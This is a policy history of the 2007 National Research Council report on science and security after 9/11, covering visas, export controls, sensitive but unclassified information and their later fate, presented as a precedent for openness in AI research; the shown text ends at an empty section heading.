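# The 2007 report "Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World" as a precedent for openness in AI research

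## How US controls on science tightened, 1982 to 2006

The US National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007) is a report on how the security measures that followed September 11, 2001 affected university science. A committee under Jacques Gansler and Alice Gast wrote it after three regional meetings in 2006, at which university and government officials discussed visas, government information that is sensitive but not secret, and rules on sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside the United States. The committee favoured open research with narrow, well-defined exceptions. The report is a possible precedent for artificial intelligence (AI), where governments and companies now face similar choices about whether to publish findings, let anyone download a trained model, or hire researchers from rival countries. The controls it dealt with go back to the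 Cold War.

### The Corson report and NSDD-189

In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was arming itself with American technology and that some of it came from universities. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), is usually called the Corson report.

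The CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency gave secret briefings to all the panel's members, and six of them attended further briefings that drew on every kind of intelligence source. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of militarily useful technology, including hundreds of pieces of equipment for making microchips, but that universities and open scientific communication had supplied "very little" of it. Intelligence officials attributed about 70 percent of the significant acquisitions to Soviet and East European intelligence services. The agencies could not give the panel any example of information from an American academic source damaging national security.

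The National Academy of Sciences panel gave reasons for caution about that finding. The government's committee on technology leakage had received its assignment only in late 1981, and nobody had traced information from an American laboratory all the way into a Soviet weapon. The panel also identified a more realistic risk at universities, the transfer of know-how, which is the practical skill a visitor picks up by working for months beside the people who run an experiment. Published papers contain theory and results but seldom this skill, and its transfer was a leading worry of the intelligence agencies.

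The panel recommended no restriction on university research unless the technology met all four of its tests. The technology had to be developing fast, with a short path from basic science to application. It had to have direct military uses, or be dual-use (useful for both civilian and military purposes) and involve production techniques. Transferring it had to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military gain. And the United States had to be the only source, or the only other sources had to be friendly countries that protected it equally well. For the small "gray area" of projects that met all four tests but did not merit secrecy, the panel would allow at most two contract terms. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from the project, and it could have 60 days to comment on a manuscript but could not order changes.

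President Ronald Reagan's policy had no such middle category. He issued it on September 21, 1985, as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", and distinguishes it from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the government must use classification, which formally marks its information as secret, and the funding agency must decide whether to classify the research before making the award. The directive forbids restrictions on "the conduct or reporting"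 of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out a loophole in that closing exception. Export controls are based on statutes, so the directive allows them even on unclassified research. The article also criticized the memorandum sent to cabinet officers with the directive for not mentioning caution in controlling unclassified information.

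Seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, assured Harold Brown of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that NSDD-189 "shall remain in effect". Universities have relied on that assurance ever since, but it promised less than people usually think. The administration was about to review its export controls on basic research, and Rice (2001), in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189*, wrote that the policy would hold "in the interim". The 2007 National Research Council report quotes the assurance without that phrase.

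According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), White House chief of staff Andrew Card instructed agencies in March 2002 to check whether they were inappropriately disclosing government information, especially information on weapons of mass destruction. The same month, the Defense Department issued a draft regulation that extended information controls to basic and applied research.

### Visas

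Foreign scientists first encountered the tighter controls when they applied for visas at US consulates. Consular officers use the Technology Alert List, which covers fields in which knowledge gained in the United States could be used to harm the country. The State Department created the list to keep technology from the Warsaw Pact and broadened it in 1996. *Using the Technology Alert List* (2002), the department's cable to every US post abroad, updated it in light of September 11. The list includes warheads and uranium enrichment, as well as microbiology, pharmacology, neural networks, artificial intelligence and pattern recognition. It also includes urban planning and landscape architecture, with a note that urban planning might not fall under any US law on technology transfer.

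The department did not expect its officers to know these fields. It asked them to listen for key words in an applicant's answers and to refer the case to Washington when in doubt. They had to refer the case if the applicant was a national of one of the seven countries then designated as state sponsors of terrorism and had plans that involved a listed field.

The referral went into a security review called Visas Mantis, which the government had set up in 1998 to replace several Cold War screening programmes. The officer told the applicant that the visa was temporarily refused and sent a cable describing the person and the planned work. The State Department's Nonproliferation Bureau, the FBI and other agencies searched their files. The Bureau of Consular Affairs collected the replies and told the post whether the government objected. Most agencies had 15 working days to answer, but the State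 Department had agreed to wait as long as the FBI needed.

Nobody knew how long the visa security checks took until the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, drew a random sample of 71 cases from the 2,888 that consular posts had submitted for science students and scholars between April and June 2003. GAO's *Border Security* (2004) put the average at 67 days. At seven posts in China, India and Russia, 410 cases had been waiting more than 60 days. Much of the delay came from administrative problems rather than from assessing applicants' risk. The FBI's database rejected badly formatted cables, the FBI sent its results to the State Department on compact discs, and in autumn 2003 officials took a month to notice that about 700 cases from Beijing had never reached the FBI.

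GAO's *Border Security* (2005) found that the average time to process a Mantis case had dropped to about 15 days by November 2004. The State Department had assigned five people to Mantis cases full time and built an electronic tracking system. The biggest change was probably a July 2004 agreement that the department no longer had to wait for the FBI, which released about 1,000 cases the FBI had on hold. In February 2005 the department extended the maximum length of a student's clearance from one year to four.

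Consular officers submitted roughly 20,000 Mantis cases a year, and fewer than 2 percent ended in refusal. The State Department defended the checks by saying they gave agencies useful information even on people who received visas, and the FBI's behaviour supports this. The FBI resisted making clearances valid for longer because it learned from each repeat check when a person was entering the country, where they were going and what they meant to do there. It agreed only in return for access to two databases that track foreign visitors and students. Mantis was therefore partly a means of surveillance for the FBI, and the number of refusals doesn't measure its value for that purpose.

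Universities feared that the waits would drive students elsewhere, and foreign enrolment and applications did fall for a while. The National Research Council cites NSF figures showing that in 2002 first-time, full-time graduate enrolment in science and engineering among temporary residents fell by about 8 percent for men and 1 percent for women. Surveys by the Council of Graduate Schools, an association of universities, found a substantial drop in foreign applications in 2004, in all fields and from almost every country. In 2006, after three years of decline, total foreign enrolment rose by 1 percent and the number of new foreign students by 12 percent, led by students from India and China.

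Most institutions blamed visa denials and delays for the decline. The timing fits, since waits shortened in 2004 and enrolment recovered afterwards. The National Research Council's *Policy Implications of International Graduate Students and Postdoctoral Scholars* (2005) attributes the fall in student and exchange visas after 2001 more to a rise in refusals than to a drop in applications. Mantis rarely led to a refusal, so it can hardly account for many of them. Consulates also turned students away on older grounds, such as failing to prove that they intended to return home. GAO did not try to measure the effect of the delays, and universities in other countries were by then competing for the same people. Visa policy very likely reduced the number of students who came to the United States in these years, but nobody has reliably estimated by how much.

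Visa delays hindered some security work. Sandia National Laboratories ran programmes to reduce the threat from unsecured Russian nuclear and other weapons, and it needed scientists from the former Soviet Union to attend its workshops. Between January 2002 and April 2004 it invited 305 of them, and 89 could not get visas in time.

### Sensitive but unclassified research

Sensitive but unclassified (SBU) is a name for information that an agency restricts without classifying it. The term had no single definition. According to the 2007 National Research Council report, the Government Accountability Office counted 56 designations for such information across the federal government in 2006 and found no government-wide rules for applying them. Wayne Clough, the president of the Georgia Institute of Technology, complained to the report's committee that the Department of Homeland Security might reject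 tomorrow what the Department of Energy accepted today.

The Corson panel had also proposed a category between open and secret, but it tied that category to four written tests and two modest contract terms. The "sensitive but unclassified" (SBU) category had no comparable tests or terms. The presidents of the National Academies objected to this vagueness in October 2002, warning that poorly defined categories create uncertainty for both scientists and enforcement officials. In December 2005, President Bush ordered agencies to standardise their SBU procedures, mainly so that they could share information on terrorism and law enforcement with each other. That review was still under way when the committee wrote its report.

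Universities encountered these restrictions as clauses in contracts. The Association of American Universities and the Council on Governmental Relations, two bodies that represent research universities, sponsored a survey of 20 institutions in 2003-2004. It found 138 attempts by the government to restrict publication or the participation of foreign nationals, about seven per institution. Most involved one Defense Department clause, which forbids a contractor to release unclassified information without prior approval. The count includes attempts that universities may have negotiated away, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many awards the 20 institutions held. The committee could not establish whether such clauses were becoming more common.

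The clause can also affect whether a university needs an export licence. Export controls require a government licence before a university shares certain listed technology with a foreigner, even one on its own staff. Both main sets of export rules contain a fundamental research exclusion, which exempts research from licensing only if its results are ordinarily published and shared. If a contract lets the sponsor review papers before anyone else sees them, the sponsor can hold results back, so the project may no longer qualify for the exclusion. The laboratory may then need a licence for a foreign student to work with controlled technology, even though nobody has classified the research.

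Universities could become bound by such terms without contracting directly with the government. When an agency hires a company, it often restricts publication, which is reasonable, but the company then passes the same terms down to the university that does part of the research. One speaker told the committee about a small aerospace company that repeatedly asked an agency to lift the restrictions on its university partner's open research. The agency refused, and the basic research contract fell through.

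### Deemed exports

The Commerce Department issues licences under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods and technology on its Commerce Control List. The State Department issues them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons and military technology. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country and is known as a deemed export.

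Suppose a doctoral student who was born in China and is now a Canadian citizen joins a US biology laboratory. The laboratory has a fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes, that is on the Commerce Control List, and sending its technology to China requires a licence but sending it to Canada does not. The worry, as the National Research Council describes it, is that even if the fermenter stays in the laboratory, the student could learn how it works by modifying or maintaining it and take that knowledge elsewhere. This is the kind of know-how the Corson panel discussed. In 2003 most universities would have said that the project was fundamental research, so the exclusion covered everything done in the course of it and they could give the student the manual.

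In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, issued a report proposing a much stricter reading of the export control rules. Congress had ordered Commerce and other departments to review whether the controls were keeping sensitive technology from foreign countries.

The inspector general argued that the exclusion for fundamental research covered only its results. The student could publish a paper on the microbes for anyone in China to read, but access to the fermenter was an input to the research and needed a licence like any other controlled technology. The argument relied on the exclusion's wording, which exempts what "arises from or during" fundamental research. Knowledge of how a purchased machine works does not obviously arise from the experiment that uses it.

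The inspector general also wanted to change the rules' definition of "use", which listed operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, joined by "and". Under a literal reading, the student received controlled technology only by learning all six, which someone who merely runs a fermenter never does. If "or" replaced "and", a student who learned only to operate the machine would also have received controlled technology.

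The inspector general's remaining proposal was to classify people by their country of origin, in addition to or in spite of their most recent citizenship. Our student would again count as Chinese for licensing purposes, and the laboratory would need a licence for China before a colleague could demonstrate the fermenter to them. The same requirement would apply to much ordinary equipment, including furnaces, centrifuges, gas leak detectors and portable generators.

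Critics argued from the text of NSDD-189. A 2005 CSIS paper pointed out that the inspector general mentioned the directive only in passing and overlooked its ban on restricting the "conduct" of research as well as the reporting. The critics were right about the wording, and the 2007 committee sided with them, but the directive is a presidential policy that yields to statutes, so it cannot override an export law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the licensing, had also already taken the view that technology for controlled equipment needed a licence even in fundamental research, so universities had been relying on a broader exemption than the bureau thought it had given them.

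Sue Eckert, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told the committee in May 2006 that under the existing system the government received about 1,000 applications for deemed export licences a year and refused 1 percent of them. With about ten refusals a year, licensing probably stopped very few transfers, though this figure leaves out any laboratory that avoided applying by keeping a foreign student off the equipment.

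The bureau asked for public comments on the proposals in March 2005, and its officials visited campuses to hear objections. The Defense Department meanwhile proposed a contract rule that would have required special badges for foreign nationals and separate work areas for controlled technology. Its new draft in 2006 dropped both requirements and acknowledged the fundamental research exclusion. In July 2006, after receiving overwhelmingly critical comments, the Commerce bureau withdrew its notice and set up an advisory committee to study deemed exports.

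The withdrawal ended the proposed change to "or" and the proposed birthplace test. The distinction between the results of research and its conduct remained, because the bureau's announcement repeated that a laboratory might need a licence if it released controlled technology to a foreign national during fundamental research. The student with the fermenter would still count as Canadian and could still run the machine without learning everything about it. But a university could no longer assume that calling a project fundamental meant any foreign national could take the equipment apart without a licence. In December 2006 GAO, by contrast, criticized the government for doing too little to ensure that colleges kept sensitive technology from foreign spies and terrorists.

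## What the 2007 report argued and recommended

### The committee and its meetings

The study began when the House Committee on Science asked the National Academies, the private body that advises the federal government on science, to hold meetings on university campuses. The committee wanted to know whether measures against terrorism were making it harder for universities to attract the best scientists and do leading research. The NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, commissioned and paid for the study, with no security agency among the sponsors.

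Several of the 11 members had spent years in security posts, according to the National Research Council's biographies. Jacques Gansler had been the third-ranking civilian at the Pentagon. General John Gordon had been deputy director of Central Intelligence and later President Bush's homeland security adviser. Elizabeth Rindskopf Parker had been the chief lawyer of the National Security Agency and then of the CIA, and Richard Meserve had chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The other members included Alice Gast, a chemical engineer and president of Lehigh University, as well as a microbiologist, a sociologist, a biosafety officer and a former head of MIT's research contracts office. The conclusions carry some weight because people whose jobs had involved guarding secrets endorsed them. By 2006, though, every member except General Gordon worked for a university or research institution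 or had retired from one.

The committee first met in Washington in January 2006. The agenda had separate sessions for the concerns of the security community and those of researchers (National Academies, 2006). Regional meetings followed at MIT in May, at Georgia Tech with Emory University in June, and at Stanford in September. More than half of the roughly 67 speakers worked at universities, although a few of these, such as the former defence secretary William Perry, had security backgrounds. In the preface, the co-chairs described the report as a mixture of fact-finding and discussion, and "not a typical report of the National Academies". Unlike the Corson panel, which had received secret briefings in 1982, Gansler and Gast's committee mentioned none, and it published the transcripts of its regional meetings.

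### The threats officials described

Security officials told the committee about four dangers. Terrorists might enter the country as students and use a university as cover. They might use American science as a weapon, by stealing pathogens from a laboratory or learning what they needed in a degree course. Other governments might gain a military benefit from university research. And foreign competitors might get early access to new technology and earn the profits instead of American firms.

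The committee thought the situation differed from the Cold War, and some of the differences strengthen the case for control. Unlike the Soviet Union, which already knew how to build advanced weapons, a terrorist group might lack the skills that universities teach. Biotechnology research had also moved much closer to application, which was one of the Corson panel's four tests for restricting research. By the committee's own account, then, some biology had come closer to meeting the tests for restriction.

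The officials could not always give concrete examples of these threats. Some were vague about whether their concern about China was military or commercial spying. The evidence may have been thin, or officials may have known of real cases that they couldn't describe at a public meeting. The National Research Council committee dismissed none of the concerns and concluded only that they didn't justify "extreme measures" that would seriously disrupt open science.

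Michelle Van Cleave, then head of US counterintelligence, told the committee that 135 countries collected intelligence against the United States because so much of the world's most advanced research took place there. Her figure covers all intelligence collection, so it doesn't show how many countries targeted universities or what they obtained.

### The argument for openness

The committee started from the premise that no country owns scientific knowledge. American discoveries often build on foreign work, so controls that only the United States imposes leave much of the relevant knowledge available to its enemies. Such controls also slow American scientists, who lose access to colleagues and results. The committee added that the United States gains the most from open exchange because its strong research community can put new findings to use fastest.

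US scientific strength depended on foreigners. The National Research Council reported that the foreign-born share of scientists and engineers with doctorates in the US workforce rose from 23.9 percent in 1990 to 37.3 percent in 2000. Foreign-born scientists won more than a third of US Nobel Prizes between 1990 and 2004. Driving such people away would carry a "double penalty", since the United States would lose them and its competitors would gain them. The committee believed that military security depended on economic strength, which depended on science, so damage to science was itself a security risk. It read NSDD-189 as accepting that adversaries would sometimes benefit from open research, and it thought openness was worth this drawback outside a few narrow, well-defined, high-risk areas.

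The weakest part of the argument is probably the claim that the United States exploits new knowledge fastest. Georgia Tech's president, Wayne Clough, told the committee that the US share of the world's new doctorates had fallen from 54 percent thirty years earlier to 41 percent in 2001, while China's had risen from almost none to 12 percent in about twenty years. The committee cited such trends as a reason to welcome more foreign students. But they also mean that rivals were getting better at using what Americans published, which increases the drawbacks of openness.

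Speakers at the regional meetings kept returning to three dilemmas, which the National Research Council set out in its introduction:

- A paper on a pathogen could give terrorists a recipe. But much of this research takes place abroad, and withholding it could delay treatments for the people an attack infects.
- Dual-use exports could help an adversary's military. But if the United States blocks a sale, American companies lose ground to foreign ones that face no such controls.
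- Foreign students may take their knowledge of dual-use technology home. But many stay, and licensing their access to equipment could deter the people on whom the American lead depends.

The argument that controls are futile is strong for a machine that other countries already sell, but weak for a new laboratory result, which nobody else has until its discoverers publish it.

### Contracts, control lists and visas

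Recommendations 1 to 3 were mainly about getting agencies to follow NSDD-189, which was already policy. Federal contracting rules contained much of its wording, but contracting officers and universities sometimes didn't realise this. Recommendation 1 was to put that wording into every university contract for basic and applied research, with more uniform instructions across agencies. Recommendation 2 was for agencies to tell companies that they could drop limits on publication and foreign nationals from university subcontracts without asking permission. This would have saved the aerospace project that collapsed because an agency refused to lift such terms. Recommendation 3 was to repeat the 2003-2004 survey of restrictive clauses every year, extend it to the SBU label and publish the results.

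The committee was more cautious about SBU than its witnesses were, and asked only for a better count. Research administrators wanted the government to abolish most or all of the category, and many speakers thought the government should classify anything that affects national security and leave the rest unrestricted.

The report's most detailed example of harm involves wireless sensors. In the mid-1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded work on networks of small sensors that process data locally instead of sending it all to a central site, and an active academic field grew around them. According to the National Research Council, DARPA then classified or otherwise restricted the technology and adopted contract terms that didn't suit universities, which stifled academic work on uses such as border monitoring. The NSF later funded scientific versions, and those projects revealed limitations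 in the original military concept.

The example supports the claim that restriction hurts the country that imposes it. But part of the restriction was classification, the tool that NSDD-189 prescribes. A clear line between secret and open research doesn't help much if officials classify too much, and they have reason to. A speaker who had declassified documents at the Pentagon told the committee that "no one ever got promoted for giving away information". None of the 14 recommendations addresses overclassification.

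In Recommendation 4, the committee asked the Commerce and State Departments to review their export control lists regularly, remove outdated items and identify technologies that are critical to the military and unavailable elsewhere. This revived the Corson panel's test of whether the United States is the only source. The committee wanted the best technical experts to do the reviews, whether or not they worked for the government. It also wrote that export rules should be consistent with NSDD-189, a change that would have settled the dispute over laboratory equipment in the universities' favour. However, it didn't make this a numbered recommendation, and it left deemed exports to a commission that it hoped the government would create.

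Recommendations 5 to 7 concerned visas. The committee asked the government and universities to keep welcoming foreign students and scholars and to make it easier for them to attend conferences (5). It asked for continued monitoring of visa clearance, a Technology Alert List limited to fields with explicit security implications, and visas that last as long as the course of study (6). It also asked Congress to consider a separate visa category for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, which would give officials better data on who was applying. Finally, it asked agencies to decide whether students and scientists in fields short of workers could stay longer (7).

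These proposals rested on the principle that the government should screen people at entry and that universities should then treat them equally. The committee argued that a foreign student with a visa should have the same opportunities for study and research as an American classmate. Stanford's president, John Hennessy, argued that universities have little ability to monitor who sees what, so controls inside the laboratory would force them to refuse projects or move them into segregated units. Judith Reppy of Cornell University objected that such controls would give foreign students second-class status.

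The principle relies heavily on the visa interview. A consular officer decides before anyone knows which machines or projects a student will be using four years later. The committee also wanted longer visas and a shorter list of sensitive fields, which would leave fewer checks to catch a mistake. Its witnesses proposed that universities address this risk by reporting unusual behaviour by any student, foreign or American. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 already made one exception to the principle. It bars people from countries that support terrorism from working with "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the committee didn't ask Congress to change it.

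### Dual-use biology and publication

Biology was the hardest case for the committee's approach. Nuclear weapons research needs expensive, specialised equipment, so intelligence agencies can watch who buys it. The equipment for growing a dangerous pathogen is cheap, common and also used in harmless research. Biology was also advancing very fast. A synthetic poliovirus published in 2002 had taken three years to make, and a year later another team built a virus of similar size in two weeks.

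Two papers from 2005 had started an argument over publication. One, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, modelled a terrorist attack on the US milk supply. The other, in *Science*, described the reconstructed virus of the 1918 influenza pandemic. Most of the scientists who spoke to the committee thought the benefits of publishing such work far outweighed the risk. They argued that researchers need to know about the latest work in their field, and that hiding it would hinder terrorists very little.

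The National Research Council committee accepted that publication might sometimes be wrong, but wrote only that it "is not clear" how to identify those cases and who should decide. The report mainly argued for openness with narrow, well-defined exceptions, yet it did not define those exceptions in the field where they mattered most.

The report's witnesses disagreed about regulation. Journal editors favoured self-governance. Elisa Harris of the University of Maryland said that neither self-governance nor regulation would work without the other. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, went further, proposing surveillance of the chemicals, synthetic genes and instruments used in synthetic biology, and even of the experts. Gigi Gronvall of the University of Pittsburgh warned against too much restriction. She said that even scientists who promise to intend no harm can't guarantee that they won't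 cause any, because they often discover things by accident. She wanted better preparation for outbreaks, since prevention would eventually fail and natural epidemics would come anyway.

Some oversight already existed. In 2003 a National Academies committee under Gerald Fink had listed seven kinds of experiment that deserve scrutiny, such as those that make a pathogen spread more easily or harder to detect. The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could only advise. Local biosafety committees did the day-to-day review, but the rules required them only at institutions with federal funding for recombinant DNA work. David Relman of Stanford told the 2007 report's committee that members of these local committees didn't know how to think about the misuse of science.

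Recommendation 8 was that the government should develop oversight of dual-use biology that works with other countries' systems, because purely American rules would burden only American scientists. Recommendation 9 was that the Department of Health and Human Services should create a training programme in biosafety and biosecurity review. The committee added that funding agencies should check that a local committee had reviewed a project before the experiments began. These steps are sensible for deciding which experiments to do, but they don't help an editor who receives a worrying manuscript.

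### Research on threats and a standing commission

The committee wanted the government to understand threats better before acting on them. In Recommendation 10, it asked for more funding for the social sciences, especially languages and the study of foreign regions. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at UCLA, told the committee that the NSF had made 141 political science grants, worth $29 million, since September 11, and that none had gone to the study of US intelligence agencies. In Recommendation 11, the committee asked for funding for research on assessing security risks and on the costs and benefits of security measures that affect universities. It called the prevailing policy of "risk minimization" one-sided because the policy did not account for the costs of such measures.

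Officials usually consulted universities only after an agency had proposed a rule and researchers had protested, as happened with deemed exports. In Recommendation 12, its most ambitious, the committee therefore proposed a permanent Science and Security Commission under the president's national security adviser and the director of the White House science office. Security agencies, research agencies, universities and industry would have seats. The commission would first review export controls and the assumptions behind visa policy for students and scholars.

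The committee considered basing the commission at the science office, the NIH or the NSF. It chose the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, so that universities would come to understand how security officials think. It also considered expanding an FBI advisory board of university presidents but judged the range of issues too wide. Academic members would hold security clearances so that officials could show them the evidence for a threat. This was a direct remedy for the missing examples, though other researchers would have to trust colleagues who had seen evidence they could not discuss.

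The last two recommendations addressed how little scientists and security officials knew about each other's work. Senior university leaders should teach staff and students the rules on export controls and select agents and ensure that they comply (13). Universities and security agencies should set up fellowships that place scientists in the agencies and security officials on campus (14).

### How strong the evidence was

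The committee wanted agencies to weigh the benefits of each control against its harms, but it couldn't do this itself. Most of its evidence of harm was testimony from people subject to the controls, and it didn't estimate how much research the controls had prevented or delayed. It wrote that the economic impact of foreign scientists could be "inferred from, if not proven by" their presence in American institutions. In arguing for Recommendation 11, the report conceded that methods for comparing risks and benefits still needed development.

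The conclusion that openness was worth the risk was therefore a judgement by experienced people, not a calculation. Those arguing for tighter security had no calculation either. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2006), a 2005 federal report had found that foreign efforts to obtain sensitive technology imposed a significant cost on the country that was difficult to quantify. Even so, the harms on one side can be easier to measure than those on the other. Lost students and delayed papers accumulate gradually, and someone could count them with enough effort, but a biological attack might happen once or never, so the absence of past attacks is weak evidence of how likely one is.

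The committee's evidence showed that the worst of the visa problems had passed. Waits had shortened, enrolment had begun to recover, and in November 2006 the State Department extended exchange programmes for professors and researchers from three years to five. The committee wrote that earlier concerns about undue restrictions on foreign students "have been allayed". Its visa recommendations were therefore mostly meant to sustain this improvement.

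The GAO report, published in December 2006, raises a harder problem for the committee. Investigators found that the 13 universities they visited relied almost entirely on the fundamental research exclusion, including in artificial intelligence and robotics. Of the 865 deemed export licences that the Commerce Department processed in fiscal year 2006, 99.7 percent were for industry, and only two universities had applied in the previous few years. The exclusion may have been working as intended, so that universities rarely needed a licence, or they may have been failing to apply when they should, as some officials feared. Neither Commerce nor State had checked, although the government already held data on foreign students' subjects and on the research it funded. The State Department had never visited a university to check compliance.

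The National Research Council overstated GAO's criticism by summarizing it as a failure to keep technology from "foreign spies and terrorists". GAO criticized the two departments for not assessing the risk and for giving universities poor guidance, but it did not establish that technology had leaked. The committee had also heard that the refusal rate for deemed exports was 1 percent, but GAO's figures show that nearly all the applications came from companies. The low rate is therefore almost no evidence about the risk at universities.

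GAO did support one of the universities' complaints. Some university officials said that contracting officers were inserting restrictive language more often, a trend the committee had been unable to confirm. *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations*, a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, criticized GAO for not pursuing the point.

Even security officials were unsure that the controls worked. Stewart Baker, the assistant secretary for policy at the Department of Homeland Security, told the MIT meeting that immigration, visa and export control policy were not the answer, and that he wasn't convinced anyone had it. Van Cleave warned that a country locked down against every threat would become a society Americans "wouldn't want to be". The committee took Baker's remark as support for shortening the control lists, and it does help that case. But Baker did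 not doubt the threat, and someone who shares his view could just as well look for stronger tools.

The committee also limited itself to relations between government and universities, although it called the role of companies critical and wanted scientists and engineers from industry on the proposed commission. The report therefore contains no advice on what a company should publish or how it should treat its foreign researchers, which limits its use as a precedent for AI, where companies build the most advanced systems. The committee had no objection to publication restrictions in companies' own contracts. NSDD-189 offers companies little help either, since its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work.

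## What became of the recommendations, 2007 to 2026

### Deemed exports

Two months after the National Research Council published its report, an advisory committee that the Commerce Department had set up in 2006 reached similar conclusions about deemed exports. Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, chaired the committee, which heard both classified and public evidence. General John Gordon sat on this committee and the National Research Council's.

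The Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) called the existing rules "increasingly irrelevant", because enemies could get most of the knowledge from other countries. It recommended strict controls on a few technologies with serious military uses and much looser controls on everything else. It argued that the United States had lost its dominant position, and that a country that closed off its own science would lose access to the larger body of knowledge produced elsewhere. This argument still works if rivals catch up, unlike the National Research Council's, which depended on the United States exploiting new findings fastest.

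Three companies accounted for 54 percent of the roughly 900 deemed export applications a year. The government had rejected 4, 9, 6, 4 and 1 applications in the five most recent years. Prosecutors had only ever brought one violation to trial. The United States was the only member of the multilateral export control agreements that licensed deemed exports. Other members relied mostly on visas, intelligence and commercial law.

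The committee also found gaps in the rules, which someone worried about security could cite just as easily. Two people working together could each learn three of the six functions in the definition of "use" without needing a licence. Most of the export violations of all types that the committee knew about involved US citizens, whom the deemed export rule doesn't cover.

It proposed replacing the licensing process with seven questions, including whether the knowledge was available elsewhere and whether its military use was significant. Universities and companies that met certain criteria could become "trusted entities", and their staff could move within them without separate licences. Outside experts would review the control list every year, and anyone who wanted to keep an item on it would have to justify doing so.

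Augustine's committee was stricter than the National Research Council on two points. Under its proposals, officials would assess each person's "probable loyalties" from their country of birth, past residences and activities, which revived part of the inspector general's birthplace test. Agencies could also forbid publication of particular results without classifying them. Augustine told Physics Today in *Deemed export controls expected to be eased* (2008) that the panel thought it prudent to give the government this kind of "opening", but he granted that people could abuse it. An official of the Association of American Universities asked how a university was supposed to determine a student's loyalties. The National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, joined eleven other groups in questioning whether the recommendations were practical (NFTC, 2008).

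The Commerce Department adopted the modest recommendations but kept the licensing system. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export Advisory Committee (DEAC) Report* (2008), a set of slides from April of that year, officials planned a review of the control list, more outreach, an exception for transfers within a company and a wider look at applicants' past nationalities. In May they created a committee on emerging technology, partly because commenters had said that the list was not keeping pace with technology and that university experts should help update it, as the bureau explained in *Establishment of the Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee* (2008). This came close to the National Research Council's Recommendation 4.

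The birthplace test was not adopted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) wrote into the rules that a deemed export goes to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese-born Canadian student who uses a fermenter is therefore still treated as Canadian.

The same rule produced the present definition of fundamental research, in section 734.8 of the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the text in force in August 2026, keeps NSDD-189's test that results are ordinarily published and shared, and adds mathematics to the covered fields of science and engineering. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology or software that arises from such research is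 exempt if the researchers intend to publish it and are free to do so. A sponsor may check a manuscript for its own proprietary information or to protect patents. Research that loses the exemption because of other restrictions regains it once those restrictions end.

A note to the section still distinguishes the results of research from the technology used to do it, so a controlled, unpublished manual for the fermenter isn't exempt. Six commenters objected that an earlier draft of the note narrowed the protection NSDD-189 gives to the conduct of research. The Bureau of Industry and Security shortened the note but kept the distinction. Another commenter said that classification was the only way the government could restrict research it funded, and the bureau replied that this was incorrect. The 2007 committee had wanted the export rules to conform to NSDD-189, but it did not get this for laboratory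 equipment.

One improvement went beyond the report's recommendations. The definition now applies wherever the research takes place, so a company that intends to publish its findings can use it, just as a university can.

### From SBU to CUI

In a 2010 executive order, *Controlled Unclassified Information*, President Barack Obama called the government's labels for sensitive information an "inefficient, confusing patchwork". Agencies had been using more than 100 different markings, according to *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, UC Santa Cruz's guide for its staff. The order replaced them with a single system, controlled unclassified information (CUI), under the National Archives.

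The order mostly reorganized the labels, though it did reduce some restrictions that agencies had been applying out of habit. An agency can apply the label only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protection, and must not apply it if there is significant doubt. Agencies therefore lost the freedom to invent restrictions. But the order also forbids the National Archives to turn down any information that has such a legal basis. The Archives can merge and rename categories, but it can't decide that there are too many, and an agency that wants a new one can write a regulation.

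Even tidying up the labels went slowly. The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Information Security Oversight Office Performance Audit* (2024) found that the office running the programme had not carried out all its responsibilities. In September 2026, almost 16 years after the order, the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-07* (2026) was still setting out what every agency's programme must contain. One requirement is a process for challenging a label, which would have helped the administrators who complained in 2006.

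Recommendation 1 has made late progress in contracts, which universities care about most. In 2025 the government proposed a contracting rule on CUI that exempted some basic and applied research from its basic safeguarding requirements, citing NSDD-189. In *FAR Case 2017-016* (2025), the university associations ACE, AAU, APLU, COGR, and EDUCAUSE supported the exemption but wanted the directive's definition of fundamental research treated as a starting point. The Trump administration then moved the CUI provisions into a general overhaul of federal contracting rules. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, reported in August 2026 that the new rules, still in draft, contained fundamental research exclusions and met its earlier concerns. COGR, the Council on Governmental Relations, also reported that the Defense Department reaffirmed its commitment to NSDD-189 in 2025.

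### The commission and its substitutes

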